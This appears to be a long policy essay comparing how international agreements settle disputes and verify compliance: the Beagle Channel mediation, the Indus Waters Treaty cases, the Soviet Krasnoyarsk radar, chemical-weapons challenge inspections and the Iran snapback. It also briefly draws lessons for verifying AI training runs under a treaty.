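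It is harder to explain why Argentina made the promise barely two weeks after preparing to invade.

By 23 December the Pope's envoy was about to arrive, which forced the junta to choose at once. The usual explanation is the Pope's standing, since both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic and attacking while his envoy was on the way would have been difficult to justify at home. Francisco Orrego, a Chilean negotiator, and Dante Caputo, Argentina's foreign minister from 1983, both thought no state would have had enough authority to restrain Argentina. Cubillos thought several countries could have done it, including Switzerland. But the Pope's standing cannot have changed much since 11 December, when he wrote to both presidents. The junta still refused him as mediator the next day and went on planning its invasion.

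A war could also have been very damaging. Observers speculated that Peru and Bolivia might attack Chile to recover land lost in the nineteenth century, and that Brazil might then join on Chile's side. An American official warned that Argentina would look like the aggressor. But these dangers were already apparent when the junta prepared to invade. Alles points out that neither side changed its view of their relative strength during the crisis, and that Argentine officers thought Argentina was stronger. Fear of these dangers may have persuaded some officers, but it does not explain the sudden change.

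If the report of bad weather is correct, the weather delayed the landing long enough for the Pope's message to arrive first. The weather cannot explain why Argentina did not attack on the 24th, or why it later agreed to withdraw.

Alles looks instead at the struggle inside the Argentine regime. He uses the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea that a government negotiates at two levels, with its rival abroad and with whoever must accept the agreement at home. Each extra faction with a veto can reduce the number of acceptable deals. For most of 1978, hardline officers could block whatever the diplomats arranged. Alles argues that a settlement became possible when Videla, with some help from groups outside the government, contained these officers and regained control of diplomacy.

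This explains better than the alternatives why the junta refused the Pope's mediation in December and accepted it in January. It does not fully explain what strengthened Videla, though the Pope's intervention is an obvious candidate. The envoy's mission most likely gave the moderates an argument they had lacked on 12 December, and the weather may have given them time to use it.

The same struggle gave Chile reason for doubt, since the junta had overruled the president once and could do so again. Moving the troops back would at least give Chile some warning if the hardliners returned to power.

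### A proposal that Argentina would not accept

The mediation opened in Rome in May 1979. Samoré usually met the delegations separately and began with easier subjects such as fishing and navigation. By September 1980 each side had written two rounds of proposals without coming much closer. On 12 December the Pope presented a proposal of his own.

| | Award, 1977 | Papal proposal, 1980 | Treaty, 1984 |
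|---|---|---|---|
| The three islands | Chile | Chile | Chile |
| Sea to the east and south-east | Undecided beyond the Hammer | A narrow Chilean zone and a wide Argentine one, with resources shared in both | Divided by a boundary, with most of the Atlantic side going to Argentina |
| Argentine facilities on the islands | None | A limited number | None |
| Argentina's response | Declared it void | Never formally replied | Signed it |

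Chile accepted the proposal within a month. In March 1981 Argentina told the Vatican it had grave misgivings because it would receive no islands and Chile would still reach too far into the Atlantic. Negotiators from both countries told Laudy that the sharing arrangements were probably unworkable.

Argentina had now resisted two neutral plans that left the islands with Chile. The second was only advice, so Argentina did not need to declare it void, and the mediator, Samoré, could keep working. His continued involvement helped in April 1981, when the two countries arrested each other's officials and Argentina closed the border. Samoré put the territorial questions aside for several months to deal with the crisis. After the Pope appealed to both governments, they released their prisoners and reopened the border.

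The next crisis began in January 1982, when Argentina announced that it would let the 1972 treaty lapse at the end of its ten-year term. Chile would have to either go to the International Court of Justice that year, which might lead to war, or perhaps lose the right to do so for good. After nine months of talks, the two countries extended the treaty for this dispute alone. An AI agreement with a fixed term could put similar pressure on an accuser to act before its rights expired.

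### The Falklands defeat and civilian rule

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims, and by June it had lost the war. The junta had kept its promise not to attack Chile, but the invasion showed that it was still willing to take islands by force.

Laudy credits the final settlement mostly to the defeat and the return to civilian rule. The defeat discredited the military's nationalist programme and hastened elections. Key Argentine negotiators confirmed to him that an agreement had been impossible before President Raúl Alfonsín took office in December 1983.

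The sequence of events suggests that the Falklands defeat alone was not enough to settle the dispute. For eighteen months afterwards the junta was too weak to conclude anything, and it even rejected the Pope's suggestion of a separate non-aggression agreement. Yet the main bargain took shape before the junta left. In July 1983 a Chilean negotiator, Santiago Benadava, met Julio Barberi, the Argentine ambassador to the Netherlands, in The Hague. They drafted an unofficial paper in which Argentina gave up the islands and the planned facilities, while Chile gave up its share in the wide Argentine sea zone and settled for a narrow territorial sea. Both governments agreed to negotiate on that basis. The defeat probably made Argentina willing to consider this concession, and civilian rule supplied a government able to sign it. Chile remained a dictatorship throughout, so peace between democracies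 cannot explain the settlement.

The mediation contributed as well. The Vatican separated ownership of the islands from control of the sea, which judges applying the 1881 treaty could not easily have done. That allowed Argentina to gain something in return for the islands. The Vatican also kept both governments talking for five years, until Argentina's government changed.

The negotiations moved quickly under Alfonsín. Argentine voters approved the treaty in a non-binding referendum on 25 November 1984, and the foreign ministers signed it at the Vatican four days later. It took effect on 2 May 1985, eight years after Britain announced the award.

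The new treaty again provides for arbitration, despite what had happened to that award. A dispute goes first to negotiation and then to a conciliation commission, which has six months to propose terms. If either side rejects the terms, either can take the case to arbitration. Neither can reopen a question that the two have finally settled, but a tribunal can hear a claim that the settlement is invalid, whereas in 1978 Argentina had declared the award invalid on its own.

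## The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since independence in 1947, and for most of that time they have also followed a treaty on sharing the rivers of the Indus basin. The World Bank brokered the treaty, which both governments signed on 19 September 1960. In April 2025 India announced that it would stop applying the treaty, but two neutral bodies are still hearing cases under it.

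### Commissioners, an engineer and a court

The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers (the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi) and gives Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). The western rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory before they reach Pakistan, where they supply 80 per cent of the irrigated farmland (Latif 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but only run-of-river ones, which use the natural flow and store very little water.

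Small design choices in such a plant can have large effects downstream. Gates low in a dam let the operator flush out silt, but they also make it easier to empty the reservoir and refill it when Pakistani farmers need the water. The treaty therefore limits the position of gates and intakes, the height of the dam, and the "pondage", which is the water a plant may hold back briefly to generate power when demand is high.

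Any disagreement goes first to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country. The commissioners exchange river data, inspect each other's works and meet at least once a year. If they cannot agree on a technical matter listed in the treaty, either side can take it to a neutral expert, a senior engineer whose decision is binding. Other disputes go to negotiation between the governments and then to a court of arbitration. The court has up to seven members, two chosen by each country and three neutral ones. If the governments cannot agree on the neutral members, outsiders named in the treaty, including the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, choose them.

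The World Bank appoints the neutral expert when the two countries cannot agree on one, and it helps to set up the court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025), calls the Bank's role "essentially ministerial", meaning that it carries out the procedure without judging the request. (The Permanent Court provides the secretariat for both bodies, and newspapers often credit it with rulings that the treaty's own court made.)

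### Baglihar and Kishenganga

Pakistan objected to the design of Baglihar, an Indian plant on the Chenab, and asked for a neutral expert in January 2005. The World Bank chose Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who ruled in February 2007. He let India keep the large, low gates that Pakistan most disliked, because silt would otherwise fill the reservoir. But he told India to lower the planned dam by 1.5 metres, raise the intakes by three metres and cut the pondage from about 37.5 million cubic metres to 32.6 million. Pakistan had argued for little more than 6 million. Both governments claimed success, although India had won on the gates, the issue that mattered most for its later dams.

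The next case was about Kishenganga, where India planned to divert water through a tunnel from one tributary of the Jhelum to another, leaving less for a plant that Pakistan was building downstream. Pakistan took the dispute to a court of arbitration in 2010. In September 2011 the court allowed India to keep digging the tunnel at its own risk, but barred it from building any permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent the river's flow from being restored. This partial standstill covered only the work that would have been hardest to undo.

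The court ruled in February 2013 that India could divert the water, partly because India had committed to its plant before Pakistan committed to its own. In December it required India to leave at least nine cubic metres per second flowing in the original river. The court also barred India from emptying the reservoirs of future run-of-river plants to flush out silt, except in an unforeseen emergency. That ban restored part of what Pakistan had lost over Baglihar.

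### Two referees for the same dams

These cases gave India reason to prefer an engineer and Pakistan reason to prefer a court. The two countries next disagreed about the designs of the Kishenganga plant and Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. Syed Akbaruddin, India's former ambassador to the UN, writes in Hindustan Times' *Muddied legal waters of the Indus Treaty* that Pakistan first asked for a neutral expert and then withdrew the request. On 19 August 2016 it asked for a court of arbitration instead. On 4 October India asked for a neutral expert to decide questions that, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, were essentially identical to some of Pakistan's.

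| | Neutral expert | Court of arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it in 2016 | India | Pakistan |
| Members | One engineer | Lawyers and engineers |
| Subject | Listed technical questions | Other disputes, including what the treaty means |
| Power to halt construction | None, by the expert's own ruling in 2025 | Yes |

The choice between a court and an expert could also affect every later dam. Hum Urdu's *Hague court orders India to ‘let flow’ Western River waters for Pakistan* reports the court's view that its awards bind later courts and experts, whereas an expert's decision binds only for the project concerned.

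India argued that the treaty does not allow two proceedings on the same technical question, and that a dispute cannot go to arbitration while an expert is dealing with it. This is a reasonable reading, but Pakistan had asked for the court of arbitration six weeks before India asked for the expert. The treaty lets each body decide whether it can hear a case, and neither can stop the other.

In December 2016 the World Bank paused both appointments because it feared contradictory rulings. The pause left Pakistan without a referee until 2022. It did not apply to construction, and India opened the Kishenganga plant, one of the two in dispute, in 2018.

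The Bank finally made both sets of appointments. India boycotted the court, which now sits with five members because India never named its two. In July 2023 the court unanimously rejected India's objections to its jurisdiction. Akbaruddin replies that a court's power to examine its own jurisdiction cannot create consent that India never gave. But India took part in the proceedings before the neutral expert, Michel Lino, and engineers from both countries joined a visit to the two plants in June 2024. In January 2025 Lino ruled that he also had jurisdiction.

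### Concrete before the decision

Lino's proceedings moved more slowly than the building work at Ratle. In response, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026), Pakistan asked Lino in February 2025 to obtain a promise that India would not start pouring concrete for the spillway, the part of the dam that releases surplus water, until at least 30 days after his second site visit. India answered that this amounted to an interim order, which the treaty gives a neutral expert no power to make.

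Lino agreed with India on 11 April 2025. He noted that India planned to start the spillway and intakes at the end of 2025 and finish them in the second half of 2027, while his decision would probably come in 2027. He warned that India might have to modify work it had already completed, but he did not press the point because India had assured him that it knew his final decision would bind it.

Twelve days later India announced it was suspending the treaty. India may well have been sincere when it gave the assurance, but an attack unrelated to the dam changed its policy. A halt in construction would still have protected Pakistan, at least until India restarted work.

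### The treaty "in abeyance"

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and said the next day that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in an independent investigation, according to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*. The two countries had no standing commission of inquiry for attacks of this kind, so India could ignore the offer without breaking a promise. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two sides fought for four days before a ceasefire.

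India also asked Lino to suspend the case it had brought. He refused on 17 June, because agreeing would have let one party decide when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India then withdrew.

On 27 June the court held unanimously that the abeyance did not affect its competence. Under a well-established rule of international law, a party cannot remove a court's jurisdiction through its actions after a case has begun. The court did not yet decide whether the abeyance was lawful. India's foreign ministry rejected the ruling and said in a statement carried by NE Herald that India was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" while the treaty was in abeyance.

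India's reaction was predictable because it had never recognised the court. Its withdrawal from Lino's proceedings is more revealing because India had chosen that forum. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* reports that in 2023 the government called the neutral expert the appropriate mechanism. India may have been sincere in arguing about the proper forum, but winning that argument would not have kept it in the procedure after Pahalgam.

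Both bodies carried on without India. In August 2025 the court ruled that India must generally "let flow" the western rivers, with only narrow exceptions for hydroelectric plants. A further award in May 2026, described in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), requires India to base a plant's pondage on realistic forecasts of how the plant will operate, so that India cannot justify more storage by assuming an unlikely pattern of demand.

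Lino held a five-day meeting in Vienna in November 2025 that only Pakistan attended. Pakistan asked him to rule early on parts of the Ratle design because India was building quickly. He refused in December, saying that the parts of the design are closely connected and that deciding some of them first could ruin the quality of his decision. He did not think saving a few months was worth that risk. He planned to finish around the end of January 2027, but the expected date has since moved to July 2027, nearly eleven years after the two governments made their requests.

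### The rulings of August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the court decided unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning. The treaty has no suspension clause and continues until both countries ratify another treaty to end it. The court identified possible justifications from India's public statements and letters, and examined each one.

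India had complained that Pakistan refused to renegotiate the treaty. The court found no duty to renegotiate, and it cited letters in which Pakistan had said it was willing to discuss changes. It held that terrorism, even if India's allegations were true, would not breach a treaty that deals only with water, and that it had not prevented India from building plants on the western rivers. India had also pointed to population growth, energy demand and climate change, but the court thought these were foreseeable in 1960, were not central to the agreement, or did not radically change India's obligations. The court also rejected the argument that the abeyance was a lawful countermeasure, partly because it disabled the procedures for settling disputes.

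Akbaruddin's best objection is that the court said too little about how the treaty's inspections, data exchanges and meetings could work after Pahalgam. The treaty depends on these, and they need some good faith on both sides. The court could declare that the treaty's duties still exist, but it could not make Indian officials attend a meeting.

The court also issued an interim order on Ratle to protect Lino's proceedings, which he had been unable to do himself. India may continue the project, but it must not pour concrete above certain levels in the dam wall and the power intake until 90 days after Lino's final decision. It must also report changes to its construction schedule. The court reasoned that India would otherwise finish much of the work before Lino ruled, and that removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be extremely difficult and expensive.

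India's foreign ministry responded that the court's rulings "will have no effect on India's actions" on its projects, according to Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). No inspector is at the site to check the height of the concrete. India stopped sending Lino construction updates in 2025. When Pakistan gave him press reports that work had accelerated, he found them vague and partly contradictory.

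Neither government had changed its position by late November 2026. On 20 November, India said there was "absolutely no change" in its stance, according to Amar Ujala's *एससीओ सभ्यता संवाद* (2026), a Hindi news report. The first Pakistani minister India had invited since the fighting was in Delhi that day for a regional forum. Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước nước sông* reported that he said he would discuss the treaty if India formally asked.

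### Whether the treaty failed in 2025

One view is that the treaty failed when Pakistan most needed it. India stopped cooperating as soon as it wanted to punish Pakistan for something unrelated to water, and nobody could make it resume. Pakistan lost river data and inspections just when it had most reason to fear what India might do upstream. The suspension has also given the two countries something new to fight about. Arab News' *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’* (2026) quotes the chairman of Pakistan's Senate saying Pakistan would treat any attempt to block or divert its share as an act of war.

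Defenders can answer that the treaty was never meant to prevent wars over Kashmir. India and Pakistan fought in 1965, 1971 and 1999 while it was in force, and the water kept flowing under the agreed rules. The treaty may have kept engineering quarrels from adding to those conflicts, though it is hard to know whether such quarrels would have led to fighting without it.

They can also argue that the proceedings still limit what India can claim. India has avoided saying that it has terminated the treaty, and it can no longer say that its legal argument for suspending the treaty has gone unanswered. If the two governments resume cooperation, India may have to alter parts of Ratle to comply with Lino's decision. This constrains India's legal position, but there is no sign yet that the rulings have changed what India builds.

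India's shortage of reservoirs has probably protected Pakistan more. Seventeen months into the suspension, India could use little more of the western rivers than before, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) likewise puts large-scale storage or diversion years away. Pakistan can therefore wait for a decision in July 2027 without losing most of its water.

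The same fact makes the treaty's often-praised survival through three wars weaker evidence of a strong mechanism, because for decades India could have gained little water by breaking it. Ratle is a better test because India wants the plant and can finish it. If the concrete stays below the court's limits until 90 days after Lino rules, the order may have restrained a government that denies the court exists, though construction delays could produce the same result.

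## Arms-control commissions and the Iran snapback

The Indus treaty brings in outside engineers and judges when India and Pakistan disagree. The United States and the Soviet Union relied only on their own officials to handle disputes over their 1972 agreement to limit missile defences. These officials sat on a joint commission that heard both sides' complaints, and neither side could outvote the other.

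### A commission with no neutral member

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles, because a government that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations, and to agree on how to dismantle banned equipment. Each side was to provide information "on a voluntary basis". The SCC met privately in Geneva and had no inspectors, so each country relied on its own satellites to see what the other was building.

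Great powers have good reasons to prefer such a body. It keeps military secrets between the two delegations, and no judge can embarrass either government with a ruling. The SCC never issued a ruling, so neither side could declare one void, as Argentina did with the Beagle Channel ruling. But this also meant that a side accused of a violation could deny it for as long as it liked.

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because one in the interior could help run a nationwide defence. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet government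 said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but a secret American report concluded that it could not track space launches.

The commissioners agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose, and none of them could settle the dispute. Neutral engineers might have settled it by comparing the radar's direction and design with its claimed purpose. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that the Soviet government denounced inspections of suspicious sites as espionage, so it would very likely have refused to let the engineers in.

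### What made Moscow give way

Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the SCC never had a fair chance. It was busy under President Carter, but the first Reagan administration played it down, and public accusations of Soviet cheating made its private talks harder. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said the SCC was a forum for discussing ambiguities, when the real problem was violations. He had a point about Krasnoyarsk, but his government's low opinion of the SCC probably contributed to its poor results.

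The Soviet government began to shift its position in 1987, mostly outside the SCC. That year it let American visitors tour the site, although tours of secret Soviet military installations were virtually unheard of, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*. In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Accepting would have been a major concession for Washington, which wanted to be free to develop missile defences in space.

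The United States refused to offer anything in return for compliance with a treaty already in force. When a review of the treaty broke up in Geneva that August, it announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that Washington also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty. The Soviet government then handed the radar to its Academy of Sciences and proposed an international space research centre there. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, one ambassador said Krasnoyarsk had become a matter of "face". A ruling by neutral engineers could have helped, because giving way to them would have been less humiliating than giving way to Washington.

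In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM" and that the Soviet Union would demolish it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He argued that demolishing it would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to an agreement on strategic weapons, and entitle Moscow to press its own complaints about American radars in Greenland and England.

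Asia Times credits sustained American pressure. That is probably right about 1988 and 1989, but Washington had already complained for four years with little effect. By the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted a strategic arms treaty and limits on space-based defences more than it wanted the radar, so threatening to withhold agreements gave Washington leverage.

The SCC gave the United States a place to raise its charge quickly and repeat it. According to an American statement published by FAS (1988), the government had been urging a correction there and through other diplomatic channels for more than five years. There is little sign that this changed the Soviet answer. The accuser in the training-run case has two months, but the United States could wait longer because such radars take years to build, and this one never came into operation.

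### A vote that can only stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives the job of establishing facts to a neutral body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors routinely visit the plants that governments declare. For suspicions about other places, the convention provides for challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice because another party suspects a violation. (A draft AI treaty borrows from this convention.)

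Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place that another member controls, and the accused has no right to refuse. The accuser must explain the basis for its suspicion. The OPCW's own staff cannot start an investigation, as its director-general reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW 2025), so a suspicion is investigated only if a government is willing to make the accusation.

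The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The rule favours the accuser because the inspection goes ahead if the council is divided or does nothing.

The limits below come from Article IX and from the convention's Verification Annex.

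| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state receives the request | At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport |
| The Executive Council may stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request |
| The inspectors get access inside the site | Within 108 hours of arriving in the country |
| The inspection itself | 84 hours, unless the accused agrees to more |

The accused therefore has up to five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry to the site. For most of this time it must record every vehicle that leaves.

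Governments accepted such intrusive visits because the convention also lets them protect unrelated secrets, through a procedure called managed access. The accused government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It can ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals, or to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its innocence another way. The inspectors report both what they found and how far the government cooperated, so any obstruction becomes part of the evidence.

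These rules would only partly suit a data centre. Five days is quick enough to catch a two-month training run. But an operator can copy a half-finished model elsewhere and delete the original in much less time, without a vehicle leaving the site, whereas chemical production leaves traces that are hard to clean up. Logging off the computers would also hide what the inspectors had come to see.

### Why nobody has asked for one

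No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had used the separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons either. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

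The most favorable explanation, that the threat of inspection deters cheating, may be true for some countries but cannot be true for all, because chemical weapons have been used several times since 1997.

The OPCW has also investigated through special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Russia took the milder route of requesting a technical mission in July 2025 over alleged Ukrainian use of chemical weapons, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. In November 2026, Britain asked the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, which the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls the necessary next step. Because such missions are available, governments rarely need a challenge inspection after an attack, but the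 missions are less useful for investigating a secret factory whose owner denies it exists.

Practical problems might delay an inspection. By May 2025, 51 member states had not named where inspectors could enter, 20 had not answered adequately about visas, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. These gaps reflect badly on a system that relies on twelve hours' notice. But a determined accuser could still request an inspection, and none has tried.

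The accuser's own risks probably explain more. It has to reveal some of its evidence, which may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, because the accused is innocent or has cleaned up in time, the accused will claim vindication. The Executive Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider making it pay some of the costs. If the inspectors do find something, the council needs a two-thirds majority to act, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. A divided council may therefore fail to act on the results, though it cannot block the inspection.

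On 7 April 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people, apparently with poison gas. A week later, while an OPCW team was preparing to enter the town, American, British and French forces launched over 100 missiles at three sites that their governments linked to Syria's chemical weapons. According to TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria*, Russia blamed the strikes for the delay in letting the team in, while the American ambassador suspected that Russians had tampered with the site.

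*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. They would have lost little by waiting, because Syria was not about to become strong enough to resist them. The case against waiting is that the strikes were meant to punish an attack that had already happened and deter another. An inspection could have established what was in the buildings, but it would not have punished anyone, and Russia was protecting Syria at the OPCW and in the Security Council.

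Challenge inspections may also become harder to request the longer they go unused. Because no government has requested one in nearly three decades, the first request would look like a grave accusation, and the accused government might respond with an accusation of its own. A request would have seemed routine if governments had made them every year from 1997. AI rivals could avoid this problem by requiring each side to carry out a few inspections a year, whether or not it suspects anything.

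### The Iran deal and its reversed vote

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's compliance as a neutral body, but the eight participants handled disputes themselves through a Joint Commission.

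Any participant that thought another was breaking the deal could start this procedure:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the dispute | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers try, or an advisory board gives an opinion, or both at once | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The complainant notifies the UN Security Council, which has to vote | 30 days |

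The participants could extend the early steps by agreement. The advisory board had three members, one chosen by each side and an independent third, who was the only neutral person in the procedure. The board's opinion was not binding.

The last step contained the snapback, a penalty that returns automatically unless a decision prevents it. Ordinarily the Security Council needs a new resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA, the Council would instead vote after a complaint on whether to continue the sanctions relief. The draft it voted on in 2025, reproduced by Jewish Virtual Library (2025), would have decided that the old sanctions resolutions "remain terminated". If such a draft failed, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the sanctions came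 back.

Suppose, using invented figures, that renewed sanctions would do Iran 40 units of harm and that breaking a limit on its programme would gain it 10. If there is a 90 per cent chance that Russia or China will veto sanctions, the expected harm from cheating is only 4, so Iran gains by cheating. If nobody can veto them, the expected harm is the full 40, provided that some participant is willing to complain. Under the snapback, Britain and France could each veto the draft resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so Iran could no longer count on Russia or China to block their return.

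Snapback was far too severe for a small violation because it restored every UN sanction at once, and a participant that had used it had nothing left to threaten. The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) began the dispute procedure in January 2020 but let it drag on while they hoped to revive the deal. When the United States tried to trigger snapback that August, most Council members said it was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return.

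### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined in by bombing nuclear sites. Snapback was still available, but the threat of it stopped neither the Iranian activities that alarmed the attackers nor the attack.

Israel had never been a party to the deal, and the United States had left it, so neither had any duty to go through the Joint Commission first. Even the remaining participants had promised only to follow a procedure before restoring sanctions. The deal had no equivalent of the promise in Bryan's treaties not to begin hostilities until a commission had reported.

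Snapback also offered Israel little protection. Before the strikes, by the IAEA's estimate, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, while the deal's limit was 3.67 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60. In the terms of the earlier tables, *p* is the chance that Iran keeps its word, and L is what waiting is worth to Israel if Iran breaks it. A threat of sanctions may raise *p*, but it does not raise L, because sanctions cannot take away a finished bomb. Only a smaller stockpile, or a halt to enrichment that inspectors could monitor, would have raised L.

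The E3 might have done better to trigger snapback in 2021, when Iran first enriched to 60 per cent. Doing so might have stopped the stockpile from growing, or it might have led Iran to expel the inspectors four years earlier than it did.

### Thirty days in 2025

Resolution 2231, and the snapback with it, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to the IAEA and dealt with its stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to UKPOL's *UK, France and Germany trigger UN ‘snapback’ over Iran*. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that those talks failed. On 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Council that they believed Iran to be in "significant non-performance". Their offer remained open for the next thirty days.

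The deadline had made the E3's threat more believable, since they would lose the option if they waited past it. It also left little time to bargain two months after a war. Russia and China proposed extending the resolution until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

On 19 September the draft to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. The sanctions were due to take effect at 8 p.m. on 27 September, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025). The Russian and Chinese extension failed the day before, and the sanctions returned on schedule. They also restored a ban on enriching uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran responded by moving to suspend a recent agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections.

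The threat failed to produce a settlement although Iran had good reason to believe it. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage, so UN sanctions added less than they would have in 2015. The E3 also could not give Iran what it most needed, relief from American sanctions and an assurance against further attack. And letting inspectors find the uranium might help the United States or Israel bomb it. If, for example, restored UN sanctions would do Iran only 10 more units of harm, and keeping the uranium's location secret is worth 20, Iran will refuse to let inspectors find it even when certain that the sanctions will come.

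### Whether the sanctions exist

Russia and China say the snapback never took place. They argue that states that broke the JCPOA cannot invoke its penalties, and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired. At the September vote, the Russian representative called the E3 "chronic violators" of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) adds that the E3 violated the deal's dispute procedure.

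The resolution's wording favours the E3. The test is whether a participant believes there has been significant non-performance, and the E3, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. But the procedure they had begun in 2020 never reached a clear end, so Iran's complaint has some basis. No neutral body was responsible for settling the dispute. Because the accuser's belief was enough to start the process, it was fast and protected from a veto, but the sanctions were not based on an independent finding. The IAEA's reports on Iran's uranium could support the E3's factual claims, but not their reading of the law.

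The dispute matters because sanctions need continuing work, and the usual voting rules still apply to that work. Removing the veto from one vote restored the sanctions in law, but it could not make Russia and China help enforce them. A committee is supposed to supervise the sanctions with the help of a panel of experts. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel in April 2026. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft extending its mandate, which had eleven votes in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee still had no chair and could not work. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member. In June, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined six Western governments in calling on all states to apply them, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*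 (2026).

### Inspectors in a war zone

A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear facilities. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had seen none of the other facilities since June 2025. The IAEA could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. In its November report, the agency proposed that Iran let inspectors return gradually.

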